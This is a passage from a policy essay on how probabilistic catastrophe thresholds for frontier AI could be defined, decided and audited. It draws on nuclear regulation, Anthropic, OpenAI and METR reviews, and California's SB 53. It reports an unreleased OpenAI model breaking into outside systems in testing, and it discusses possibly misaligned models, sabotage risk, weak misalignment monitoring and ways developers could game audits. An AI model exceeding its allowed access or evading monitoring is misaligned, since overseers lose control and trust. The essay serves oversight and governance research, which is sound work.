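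This seriously limits how much AI regulators can borrow from reactor regulation. Reactor analysts can express much of their uncertainty through the failure rates of known components. With AI, more of the uncertainty is probably about whether the risk model is right and what it omits. The NRC handles both kinds of uncertainty separately from the mean.

The NRC also describes the lines on its charts as "intentionally blurry". An operator whose plant is slightly over a guideline can argue that the calculation was too cautious or left out a benefit, but only the NRC can accept such an argument. Operators who are allowed to approve their own changes can't treat a guideline as met if the calculated risk exceeds it, and must ask the NRC for approval instead. AI companies mostly approve their own models, so this stricter practice is the relevant precedent for them.

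Limits on different events can also conflict. The NRC once considered a guideline of one in a million per year for a large release of radioactive material. According to Travers, staff concluded that any such guideline would be significantly stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the agency stopped work on it in 1993. A capability threshold can also be stricter than the risk limit it stands in for if nobody compares the two.

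Part 53, a US licensing rule that the NRC finalized in 2026, lets reactor developers propose their own risk measures and targets, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In August the agency asked for comments on its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which covers acceptable ways of doing this. The EU's Code of Practice similarly has AI companies specify their own criteria for acceptable risk. An applicant allowed to choose its target could gain a lot by also choosing between the mean and the median.

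### Reporting the strength of the evidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood and confidence separately. On its likelihood scale, as Dawid notes, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The IPCC normally states a likelihood only if its confidence is at least high.

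The terms on the likelihood scale are too broad for the example threshold. The lowest, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it would apply both to a model at a hundredth of the limit and to one at nine times the limit. The two-part structure is more promising. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends stating a probability and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. This rating doesn't measure the quality of the assessor's work, since a careful assessor may have very little data. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 when it described one risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

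To turn this into a threshold, a regulator would have to say how the two parts combine. The limit might be 0.1% when the evidence is strong and 0.001% when it is weak. This works if the probability comes from the assessor's best model alone. In the example, she would report 0.01% with weak evidence, so the AI model would fail the 0.001% limit, which is reasonable given her 10% credence in a chance of 2%. But the mean of 0.209% already includes that doubt, so applying the stricter limit to it would count the doubt twice, which can also happen when a safety margin is applied to a credence.

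#### Ranges of probability

An assessor may be unable to say that she is exactly 10% sure of the higher chance. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss several alternatives to a single probability, and the simplest is a range, or imprecise probability. Suppose she will say only that her credence in the higher chance is between 2% and 10%. The mean then lies between about 0.05% and 0.21%, a range that includes the 0.1% limit.

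A range differs from a curve because the assessor doesn't say which values inside it are more likely, so it has no mean or median. If the top of the range must be below the limit, her model fails, and an assessor who wants to pass has a reason to give a range that is too narrow. If only the bottom must be below the limit, a company can pass by claiming not to know. The first rule is safer, but it can be impossible to satisfy. If an assessor starts with every credence between 0% and 100% in the higher chance, she will still have that whole range after any test that doesn't settle the question completely. To learn anything from such a test, she has to rule out some values at the start.

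### Is there a chance to be uncertain about?

All of these rules can be criticized for false precision. For example, the model in the table passes the 90% rule if the assessor is 90% sure of the lower chance and fails if she is 89% sure. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) distinguish measuring a physical property, such as an object's length, from measuring a person's lack of knowledge. A credence given to a second decimal place isn't necessarily based on closer observation of the world. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the extra numbers show doubts that a single figure would hide. That is a good reason to publish the curve, but a weaker reason to let a small difference in it decide whether a company may release a model.

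These rules are also subject to the doubt about whether a single catastrophe has a physical chance at all. Kaplan and Garrick relied on imaginary repetitions, but Dawid considers rerunning the whole world "closer to science fiction than to real science", although he accepts that picturing many possible futures can help people grasp a probability.

Bruno de Finetti showed how to use the mathematics of chance without believing that chances exist. Suppose someone thinks the order of results in a series of trials doesn't affect their probability, however long the series continues. She thinks, for example, that a failure followed by a success is as likely as a success followed by a failure. De Finetti proved that her credences must be the same as if she were uncertain about one fixed chance of success. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review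 of US government methods, describes probability on this view as a two-sided bet about the unknown chance.

The theorem applies well to repeated attempts to get a fixed set of requests past a fixed filter, but not to successive years of AI use, because the models and attackers change and the order of the years matters. So an assessor can sensibly have a curve for the filter's failure rate without having one for the catastrophe.

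This affects rules based on confidence levels. Suppose the 2% chance in the table arises because, if the model is dangerous, there is a 4% probability that a capable group exists this year and a 50% chance that such a group succeeds. The assessor treated the group's existence as a matter of chance. But the group either exists already or it doesn't, so she could equally treat its existence as a fact she doesn't know. She would then give a probability of 10% × 4% = 0.4% to the chance being 50%, and 9.6% to the model being dangerous but no capable group existing, in which case the chance is zero. She would then be 99.6% confident that the chance is below 0.1%, and the model would pass even the 95% rule.

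The model, the attackers and her evidence are unchanged, and the mean is still 0.209%. If the world is deterministic and every chance is 0% or 100%, the 95% rule would permit any model for which her credence in the disaster was at most 5%, which is fifty times the limit. A threshold based on a confidence level therefore also has to specify which facts count as fixed and which as random. Using the mean avoids that problem, but by the Principal Principle, a limit on the mean permits the same models as a limit on her credence.

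## Who has to be convinced that the threshold is met?

If the example threshold of 0.1% per year limits a named assessor's credence, she is the only person the developer has to convince. Colleagues can show her evidence or point out that her numbers are incoherent, but a colleague who is simply more worried than she is has no say. In the filter example, the chief assessor put the probability of a hidden flaw at 10%, so her credence in the disaster was 0.069%. If she resigned and her successor put the probability of the flaw at 20%, the figure would rise to 0.128% and the model would breach the threshold, even though neither the model nor the evidence about it had changed. Whoever appoints the assessor therefore has much of the power over whether the threshold is met.

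On the consensus reading, an appointed panel decides whether the threshold is met, and the rule for pooling its members' estimates determines which of them the developer needs to convince. The five outside experts put the probability of the flaw at 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The model already passes if the panel takes the median of these estimates, but it fails if the panel takes the mean. With the mean, the model would still fail if both experts who said 10% dropped to zero, but it would just pass if the most worried expert came down from 50% to 21%, which would lower the mean to 15.2%.

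Whether a physical chance is below 0.1% doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but nobody can observe that chance, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. So a threshold for physical chance needs a decision-maker. It also needs rules for who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question (the burden of proof) and how sure the decision-maker has to be (the standard of proof). A threshold for evidential probability needs all three too, because anyone can misjudge what the evidence supports.

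### The burden and the standard of proof

Suppose a law limits physical chance, and a developer must show with 95% confidence that its model complies. In the filter example, the chance is over the limit only if the filter is flawed, so the decision-maker should allow the release only if she thinks a flaw is at most 5% likely. In her place, four of the five experts would block the release. Now suppose the government must instead show that a breach is more likely than not. None of the five would then block the release, because none thinks a flaw is more than 50% likely.

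The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that the model breaches the limit, $R$ the cost of releasing a model that breaches it, and $D$ the cost of holding back a model that complies. Blocking the model has the lower expected cost when

$$pR>(1-p)D,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{D}{R+D}$$

If a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the decision-maker should block the model whenever $p$ is above 5%, which means requiring 95% confidence from the developer. The more-likely-than-not standard is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. That is hard to believe when the risk is a catastrophe, although a delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped to cure diseases.

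Anthropic has shifted the burden of proof. In October 2024 it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from its capability thresholds, so doubt counted against the model. Under the July 2026 policy, it considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so a model has not crossed the threshold if the evidence leaves the company undecided.

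The burden of proof for safeguards is still on the developer, who should make a "strong argument" that they are good enough. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a reasonable reason to leave the choice of tests open, but not to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

### Who decides at the companies

Anthropic's subject experts draft its Risk Reports, and other staff look for weaknesses in them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They share their decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

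The board and the trust must explicitly approve a report only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This requirement is sensible, because any company can be tempted to argue that its competitors would cause the harm anyway. But if the chief executive and the officer judge the absolute risk low enough without that argument, they can proceed without the extra approval.

Outsiders have less say. Anthropic is automatically required to obtain a full external review only if it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the automated-research threshold and has redacted so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, it must also arrange a review if the trust requests one. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships with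 its staff. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic hopes that their views will carry weight with its employees and the public.

AI News reported that in 2025 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed assessments and made recommendations to the company's leadership. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results.

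OpenAI published guidelines for such training in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

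A Chinese-language news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review works. One staff member looks for holes in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to respond to. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also see the documents.

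If each reviewer has a veto, the most worried reviewer decides whether the run goes ahead. Suppose three reviewers have credences of 0.04%, 0.07% and 0.15% in the example disaster, and each applies the 0.1% limit to her own credence. Their mean is about 0.087%, which is within the limit, but the third reviewer would stop the run. A veto rule is therefore stricter than a vote or an average, and the dissent report should make it harder for the reviewers to overlook a weak argument. However, all three reviewers work for the company, and a veto would delay their employer's next model.

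Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also relied on safety cases. When a model reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, an appropriate corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. An early comparison of the three companies' policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. None of these arrangements requires a company to convince an outsider before releasing a model.

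Evidential probability fits these procedures best, because reviewers at all three companies judge whether an argument is good enough rather than stating a credence or combining several people's credences. OpenAI's vetoes come closest to the credence reading, because a single worried reviewer can use one.

### When METR accepts the conclusion but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that a risk is low while disagreeing about why. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, but thought the model could in theory be reasoning "instinctively" toward misaligned goals without this being obvious in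 Anthropic's tests. It considered that unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's earlier comments, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three.

In May 2026, METR was more critical of Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and lack of detailed answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

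Whether Anthropic met an evidential threshold in that case depends on which evidence counts. It failed if the developer has to prove its case with the evidence it submits, but passed if the threshold refers to all the available evidence, including tests that somebody else had run. Requiring the developer's own evidence may be worthwhile even when everyone thinks the model is safe, because a company that can count on outsiders to fill the gaps has less reason to do the work itself, and next time the outsiders may find something worse.

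The disagreement in October was about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR published the review without redactions or changes to its conclusions.

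An invented example shows why the reasons matter. A company and a reviewer both calculate the yearly risk of the example disaster by multiplying three probabilities: that the model is misaligned, that a misaligned model can cause the disaster, and that safeguards fail to stop it. They agree on the total for the current model. The next model would certainly be able to cause the disaster if misaligned, and their other estimates stay the same.

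| Assessor and model | Misaligned | Able to cause the disaster | Safeguards fail | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer, current model | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company, next model | 1% | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, next model | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

On the credence reading, the current model meets the threshold whether the company or the reviewer is the named assessor. The next model is exactly at the limit for the company and fifty times over it for the reviewer. On the consensus reading, a panel of the two would give 0.05% for the current model under any ordinary way of averaging their estimates, and that figure alone would not reveal that they were about to disagree about the next model.

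On the physical reading, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong about the current model as well. Their actual agreement is also less reassuring than it looks. METR did not put much trust in Anthropic's argument from safeguards and alignment training, so the agreement depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, which are unlikely to stay limited for long.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its "early warning threshold". This is presumably the policy's threshold for automated research, in which case the disagreement affects whether an external review is required. A review is mandatory only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed that threshold, or if the trust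 requests one. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic has missed a crossing can't trigger a review and has to rely on the trust to request it.

### Who should set the limit?

Judging whether a model meets a limit requires evidence about the model, while setting the limit requires deciding how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits. People can easily confuse the two in a safety case, because the developer has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A reviewer who accepts the argument may be judging how dangerous the system is, how much danger is acceptable, or both.

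In aviation, the manufacturer calculates the probability, but the FAA sets the limit and decides whether to accept the calculation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and judge whether the company's assessments are adequate. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic didn't need an outsider's consent when it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, or when it then found that its models hadn't met the new definition.

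The case for letting developers judge whether a threshold is met is that they have most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. Even if that is a good reason, the public can't check the judgment. Access alone isn't enough to settle the question either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. A regulator with less access and fewer specialists could easily do worse.

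Developers also want room to change their rules as they learn. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended weakening the company's earlier commitments as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful for choosing tests and safeguards, since a method that works this year may fail on next year's models. The need for flexibility is a weaker argument for letting a company choose how much risk to impose on others.

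Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that a legislature or regulator set the limit. A strong reason for this is that the company would collect the revenue, while most of the victims would probably have had no part in the decision. The company's inside knowledge might let it show that a model has a 0.08% probability per year of killing 1,000 people, but that doesn't qualify it to set the limit, because no experiment can show that people should accept that probability.

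AI companies accept some of this argument. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to be the most lenient. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should strengthen public institutions so that these institutions can evaluate models before deployment.

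*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would accept limits on how far their systems exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each limit. But OpenAI left open the exact threshold for the first check and how a developer would pass it, and these decisions determine how strict the plan would be.

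Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew more direct criticism. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, objected that it would override significant parts of state law while making it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but argued that it had shown its commitment to safety by making sacrifices, such as adding strong biological safeguards. Those sacrifices are evidence of Anthropic's good intentions, but the limit would also apply to companies with worse intentions.

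Independent evaluators could help judge whether a threshold is met. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

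Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A supervisor has legal powers that the bank can't withdraw, whereas METR can only publish its objections. Those objections have been fairly blunt, so METR's lack of power seems a more serious weakness than any reluctance to criticize.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't want the public to depend on evaluators' judgment either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. A catastrophe would harm those scientists, but they would gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they would probably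 balance safety and speed differently. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders spot an evaluator who was incompetent or too friendly to the company.

How much power this gives outsiders depends on the kind of probability in the threshold. If the threshold refers to evidential probability or physical chance, a scientist with a better argument can show that the company misjudged whether its model complies. If it refers to the credence of the company's own assessor, the scientist can only try to change that assessor's mind. A government that set the limit at 0.1% but let each developer appoint the assessor would therefore control little more than the number. It would do better to also put the burden of proof on the developer and give the final judgment to a body that the developer can't choose or dismiss.

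## How would an auditor check compliance?

Even an independent body with the final say would need evidence to inspect. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model meets a threshold. What outsiders would need to examine depends on the kind of probability the threshold limits.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model has a 0.08% probability per year of causing the example disaster, in which use of the model kills 1,000 or more people. The limit is 0.1%. The developer multiplied three numbers: a 2% probability that a capable group attempts an attack with the model's help during the year, an 8% probability that such a group gets past the safeguards, and a 50% probability that it then succeeds. The 8% comes from a trial in which hired experts ran 50 separate campaigns against the safeguards, and four got through.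 If the other two numbers are right, the model complies as long as attackers get through at most 10% of the time.

### Did the assessor believe her own number?

If the threshold limits the chief assessor's credence, the auditor has to find out what she believed when she signed the report. The model breaches the 0.1% threshold if her credence was higher than that, which would mean she did not believe the published figure of 0.08%. If she believed that figure but had misjudged the attackers, there is no breach.

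Dated documents are the best evidence. Suppose the auditor finds a draft, written before the trial, in which the assessor put the risk at 0.15% because she thought attackers would get through 15% of the time. The auditor needs to know whether the trial explains her later move from 15% to 8%. If she had held her original opinion about as firmly as if she had seen three successes in 20 campaigns, adding the trial's four successes in 50 should have brought her to seven in 70, or 10%, which puts the risk exactly at the limit. To reach 8%, she must have given her earlier opinion no weight. She may have a good reason for that, but the auditor should ask for it.

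The auditor should also question the assessor's colleagues separately, before they can agree on a story, about which numbers she used in meetings. The auditor can also ask the assessor for the three component probabilities one day and the total on another. If she says 3%, 10% and 50%, the total should be 0.15%. A different answer might only reflect muddled thinking, but together with the old draft it would look suspicious.

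American courts already have to decide whether people believed the opinions they published. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. By analogy, a developer that published a figure of 0.08% without running any trial could be misleading readers even if its assessor believed the figure.

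An assessor's forecasting record can reveal carelessness, but not lying. Testing her on catastrophes would take centuries, so the record has to come from more common events. Suppose she gave a 10% probability to each of 40 independent events, such as outside testers getting past a particular filter within a month, and nine of them happened. If her probabilities were right, nine or more would happen less than 2% of the time. This poor record is a reason to distrust the 0.08%, but it doesn't show a breach. A regulator could guard against bad judgment by requiring assessors to have a good record before they start.

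The easiest way for a company to game the rule is to appoint an assessor who doesn't worry much about risk. Nobody has to lie, and the auditor will find nothing wrong in the files. A company could also avoid writing down its estimates until publication day, so a regulator should require assessors to lodge dated estimates with an outsider at fixed stages.

#### Redoing the assessment from the files

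If the threshold limits evidential probability, the auditor can work out what risk the evidence supports, so appointing a calm assessor doesn't help the developer comply. Suppose the developer's files contain an outside report on an almost identical set of safeguards, which attackers got past in six of 20 campaigns. If the two sets are alike, the combined record is ten successes in 70 campaigns, or about 14%. The evidence then supports a yearly risk of about 0.14%, and the model breaches the threshold even if the assessor sincerely believed the risk was lower.

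The developer could reply that the safeguards differ in ways that matter, and the auditor would have to judge the similarity without a formula. A more serious problem is that the developer would have passed if nobody had commissioned the report. A limit on evidential probability therefore needs a list of compulsory tests, because otherwise developers have an incentive not to look for evidence of risk.

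### Did the panel follow its procedure?

On the consensus reading, suppose the 0.08% is the median estimate of a panel of five experts, who said 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.08%, 0.15% and 0.32%. The developer is in breach if the agreed procedure gives a result above 0.1%, or if it didn't follow the procedure, so the auditor doesn't have to decide which expert is right.

The mean of these estimates is 0.12%, so using the median instead decided the result. The auditor should look for a protocol that named the median before the developer saw the estimates. Ideally, an outsider holds a copy, since a company can change the date on its own file. If the developer chose the median after seeing the estimates, it broke the procedure, even if the median is the better rule.

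An auditor would also check the invitation list. Suppose the developer first approached eight experts and dropped three after informal conversations. If those three would have estimated 0.12%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the median of all eight would be 0.135%, which is over the limit. The developer may have had an innocent reason for dropping them, such as that all three worked for competitors, but it should have recorded that reason at the time.

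An auditor can find conflicts of interest more easily than judge how much they matter. If the two lowest estimates came from the developer's paid consultants, the auditor can remove those estimates and recalculate the median. The median of the other three is 0.15%, so the model passes only if we trust the consultants. This doesn't prove that they were biased.

If an auditor convenes a second panel and it contradicts the first, that is weak evidence that the developer cheated, because honest panels often disagree. Suppose 40% of qualified experts would put the risk above the limit of 0.1%. A randomly chosen panel of five then has a 32% probability of producing a median above the limit, so two such panels will disagree about 43% of the time. Even panels of 25 will disagree about 26% of the time.

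A dishonest developer could also exploit this randomness. Suppose 60% of experts think the model is over the limit. Each panel of five has a 32% probability of passing it, so a developer that secretly ran three panels would have a 68% probability of getting at least one pass, which it could then publish. The auditor might find the unpublished panels through invoices or by talking to panelists. It would be simpler to make developers register every panel before it meets.

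### Is the number right?

On the physical reading, the developer is in breach if the actual chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. The auditor can start by checking whether the trial was large enough to rule that out. Attackers succeeded in four of 50 campaigns, or 8%, but a trial of this size would produce four or fewer successes one time in twenty even if the true rate were about 17%. Assuming the 2% and 50% are right, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 0.17%, not that it is below 0.1%. If attackers kept succeeding 8% of the time, the developer would need roughly 650 campaigns to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10%.

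Next, the auditor can repeat the trial. Suppose its own team succeeds in nine of 50 campaigns. The difference between four and nine could easily be luck. If the two teams were equally skilled, we can combine their results into 13 successes in 100, which implies a yearly chance of 0.13%. But a true success rate of exactly 10% would produce 13 or more successes about one time in five, so the auditor hasn't firmly established a breach either. The developer fails if it has to prove compliance with 95% confidence, but passes if the regulator has to prove a breach with the same confidence. If the regulator only has to show that a breach is more likely than not, it could probably do so.

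#### From the trial to real use

The trial's results apply only to the system that the testers attacked. The auditor should confirm that customers get the same model with the same safeguards and tools, and that the safeguards run everywhere. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year before the company noticed. Suppose a capable group has a 10% chance of finding an unprotected route to the invented developer's model. The group's chance of getting through is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100% = 17.2%, and the yearly chance of disaster rises to about 0.17%.

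Random sampling can help find such routes. If 1% of all requests skip the safeguards, a random sample of 300 requests has a 95% probability of including at least one. The sample has to cover all of the model's traffic, including requests from employees and contractors, because a sample of ordinary customers' requests would have missed Anthropic's gap.

The other two numbers are much harder to check. No trial can show whether the yearly probability of an attempt is 2% or 3%, and at 3% the total would be 0.12%. The auditor can ask how analysts arrived at the 2% and whether they considered all known plots, but that is reviewing a judgment rather than measuring a probability. The auditor could also test whether people can carry out some steps of an attack, but not whether a real attack would kill 1,000 people. So an audit can show that the developer has measured its safeguards badly, but it can't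 directly measure the full yearly probability, because that would take thousands of model-years.

A developer could game the trial by hiring weak attackers, or by rerunning it and reporting only the best result. It could also train the safeguards against the auditor's known methods, which would be harder to detect because the safeguards would stop the auditor's attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. So auditors should keep some of their methods secret and change them between visits.

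### Which part of the distribution has to comply?

A threshold that combines belief and chance might require the developer to be at least 90% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% probability that real attackers are less able than its testers and would get through 5% of the time, and a 20% probability that they are more able and would get through 20% of the time. That chance is then either 0.05% or 0.2%.

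The mean of this distribution is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.08%, which is the figure the developer published. But the developer is only 80% confident that the chance is within the limit, which is less than the threshold requires, so the model breaches the threshold. An auditor can't detect this from the published figure, and has to obtain the full distribution to check whether the probability that the chance is within the limit meets the required confidence level.

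The developer could get around the rule by treating the attackers' ability as random instead of unknown. It would then report a single probability of 0.08% and be 100% confident of meeting the limit. To prevent this, the auditor needs a list, agreed before the assessment, of which facts count as unknown and which as random.

One part of this threshold, the developer's stated confidence, is fairly easy to test. Suppose the developer's team said it was "90% confident" in each of 50 independent, checkable claims, and only 38 were true. A team that was right 90% of the time would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. An auditor could then reasonably refuse to take the team's next "90%" at face value, although the team's errors on ordinary claims might not carry over to claims about catastrophes.

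The table shows what each audit would look for and what it would conclude about the invented developer.

| Reading | What counts as a breach | Evidence that could prove it | How a developer could game the rule | Result for the reported 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | The assessor's real credence is above 0.1%, so her statement is insincere | Dated drafts and separate interviews | Appoint an assessor who seldom worries | Depends on whether she sincerely changed her mind |
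| Evidential probability | The evidence supports a probability above 0.1% | A fresh assessment from the files | Avoid collecting unwelcome evidence | Breached, at about 0.14%, if the two sets of safeguards are alike |
| Consensus estimate | The procedure gives a result above 0.1%, or the developer didn't follow it | Invitation lists and a protocol held by an outsider | Run several panels and publish one | Met if the developer chose the median and the panel properly |
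| Physical chance | The actual chance is above 0.1% | Repeated trials and samples of real traffic | Hire weak attackers | Uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.13% |
| Belief about chance, with a 90% confidence level | Confidence that the chance is at most 0.1% is below 90% | The full distribution | Reclassify unknown facts as random | Breached, at 80% confidence |

### What Anthropic's reviewers can check

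No existing audit covers everything in the table. Anthropic's routine outside review is one of the narrowest. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that the chief executive hadn't approved a Risk Report, but wouldn't have to assess whether the report's "low" risk rating was right.

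This is close to the audit that a consensus threshold needs, because on that reading a faulty procedure is itself a breach. However, Anthropic has no expert panel or pooling rule for the reviewer to check. Its procedures govern who drafts and approves an assessment, and the company could follow all of them and still produce a number that isn't credible.

Anthropic's external reviews of Risk Reports go further. The reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is strong, and they explain any disagreement with its main claims. They are therefore testing evidential probability. But Anthropic has to arrange these deeper reviews only in limited circumstances, so they are less regular than the other kind.

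Evidence that senior staff didn't believe a rating would probably come from inside the company. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback on each report. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, and the board gets quarterly updates on these complaints, including any the company finds unsubstantiated. An auditor looking for such evidence should ask for all of this material, though the policy doesn't promise it to the annual reviewer.

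### What California can enforce

California's SB 53 gives outsiders more information. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any role third-party evaluators played, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state receives only summaries and keeps them confidential.

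The law bans materially false or misleading statements, but legislators added an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The ban could still apply to some of the breaches in the table. If the invented developer's assessor believed the probability was 0.15% when the company published 0.08% as its honest estimate, the company would have trouble showing good faith. If she believed it was 0.08% but had ignored the report on the similar safeguards, the statement might be unreasonable. If she was sincere and careful but the physical chance was 0.17%, the exemption would protect the company.

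SB 53 can therefore test credence and evidential probability, but it doesn't make a developer liable just for getting the physical chance wrong. A developer that honestly reported a 5% yearly probability of the example disaster, fifty times the limit, would not have made a false statement.

California's attorney general enforces the law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. A developer that earned $100 million a month from a model would earn $1 million in about seven hours, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter it from understating a risk, though bad publicity might.

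The state would also have trouble detecting an insincere estimate. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for lacking a robust requirement for third-party verification and says the state might enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for insincere estimates, because they leave few traces outside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's whistleblower protections, excluding contractors. Some contractors test safeguards and may know that a published figure is wrong.

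#### Vague statements are harder to check

Punishing false statements could encourage companies to say less. Readers debated this in the comments on the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One commenter thought the penalty was worthwhile as long as the law also forced companies to say enough about catastrophic risk. That condition matters because a developer that calls a risk "low" gives an auditor much less to disprove than one that puts it at 0.08%.

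The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report *Trust but Verify* says California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require in companies' safety frameworks. It describes SB 53 as partly a way to generate evidence for later policies, and says the state needs a stronger ecosystem for evaluating models and assessing companies. If California wants evidence about probabilities, it should ask developers to state what kind of probability they mean and keep the dated estimates behind it. This would take companies little effort and make a later investigation much easier.

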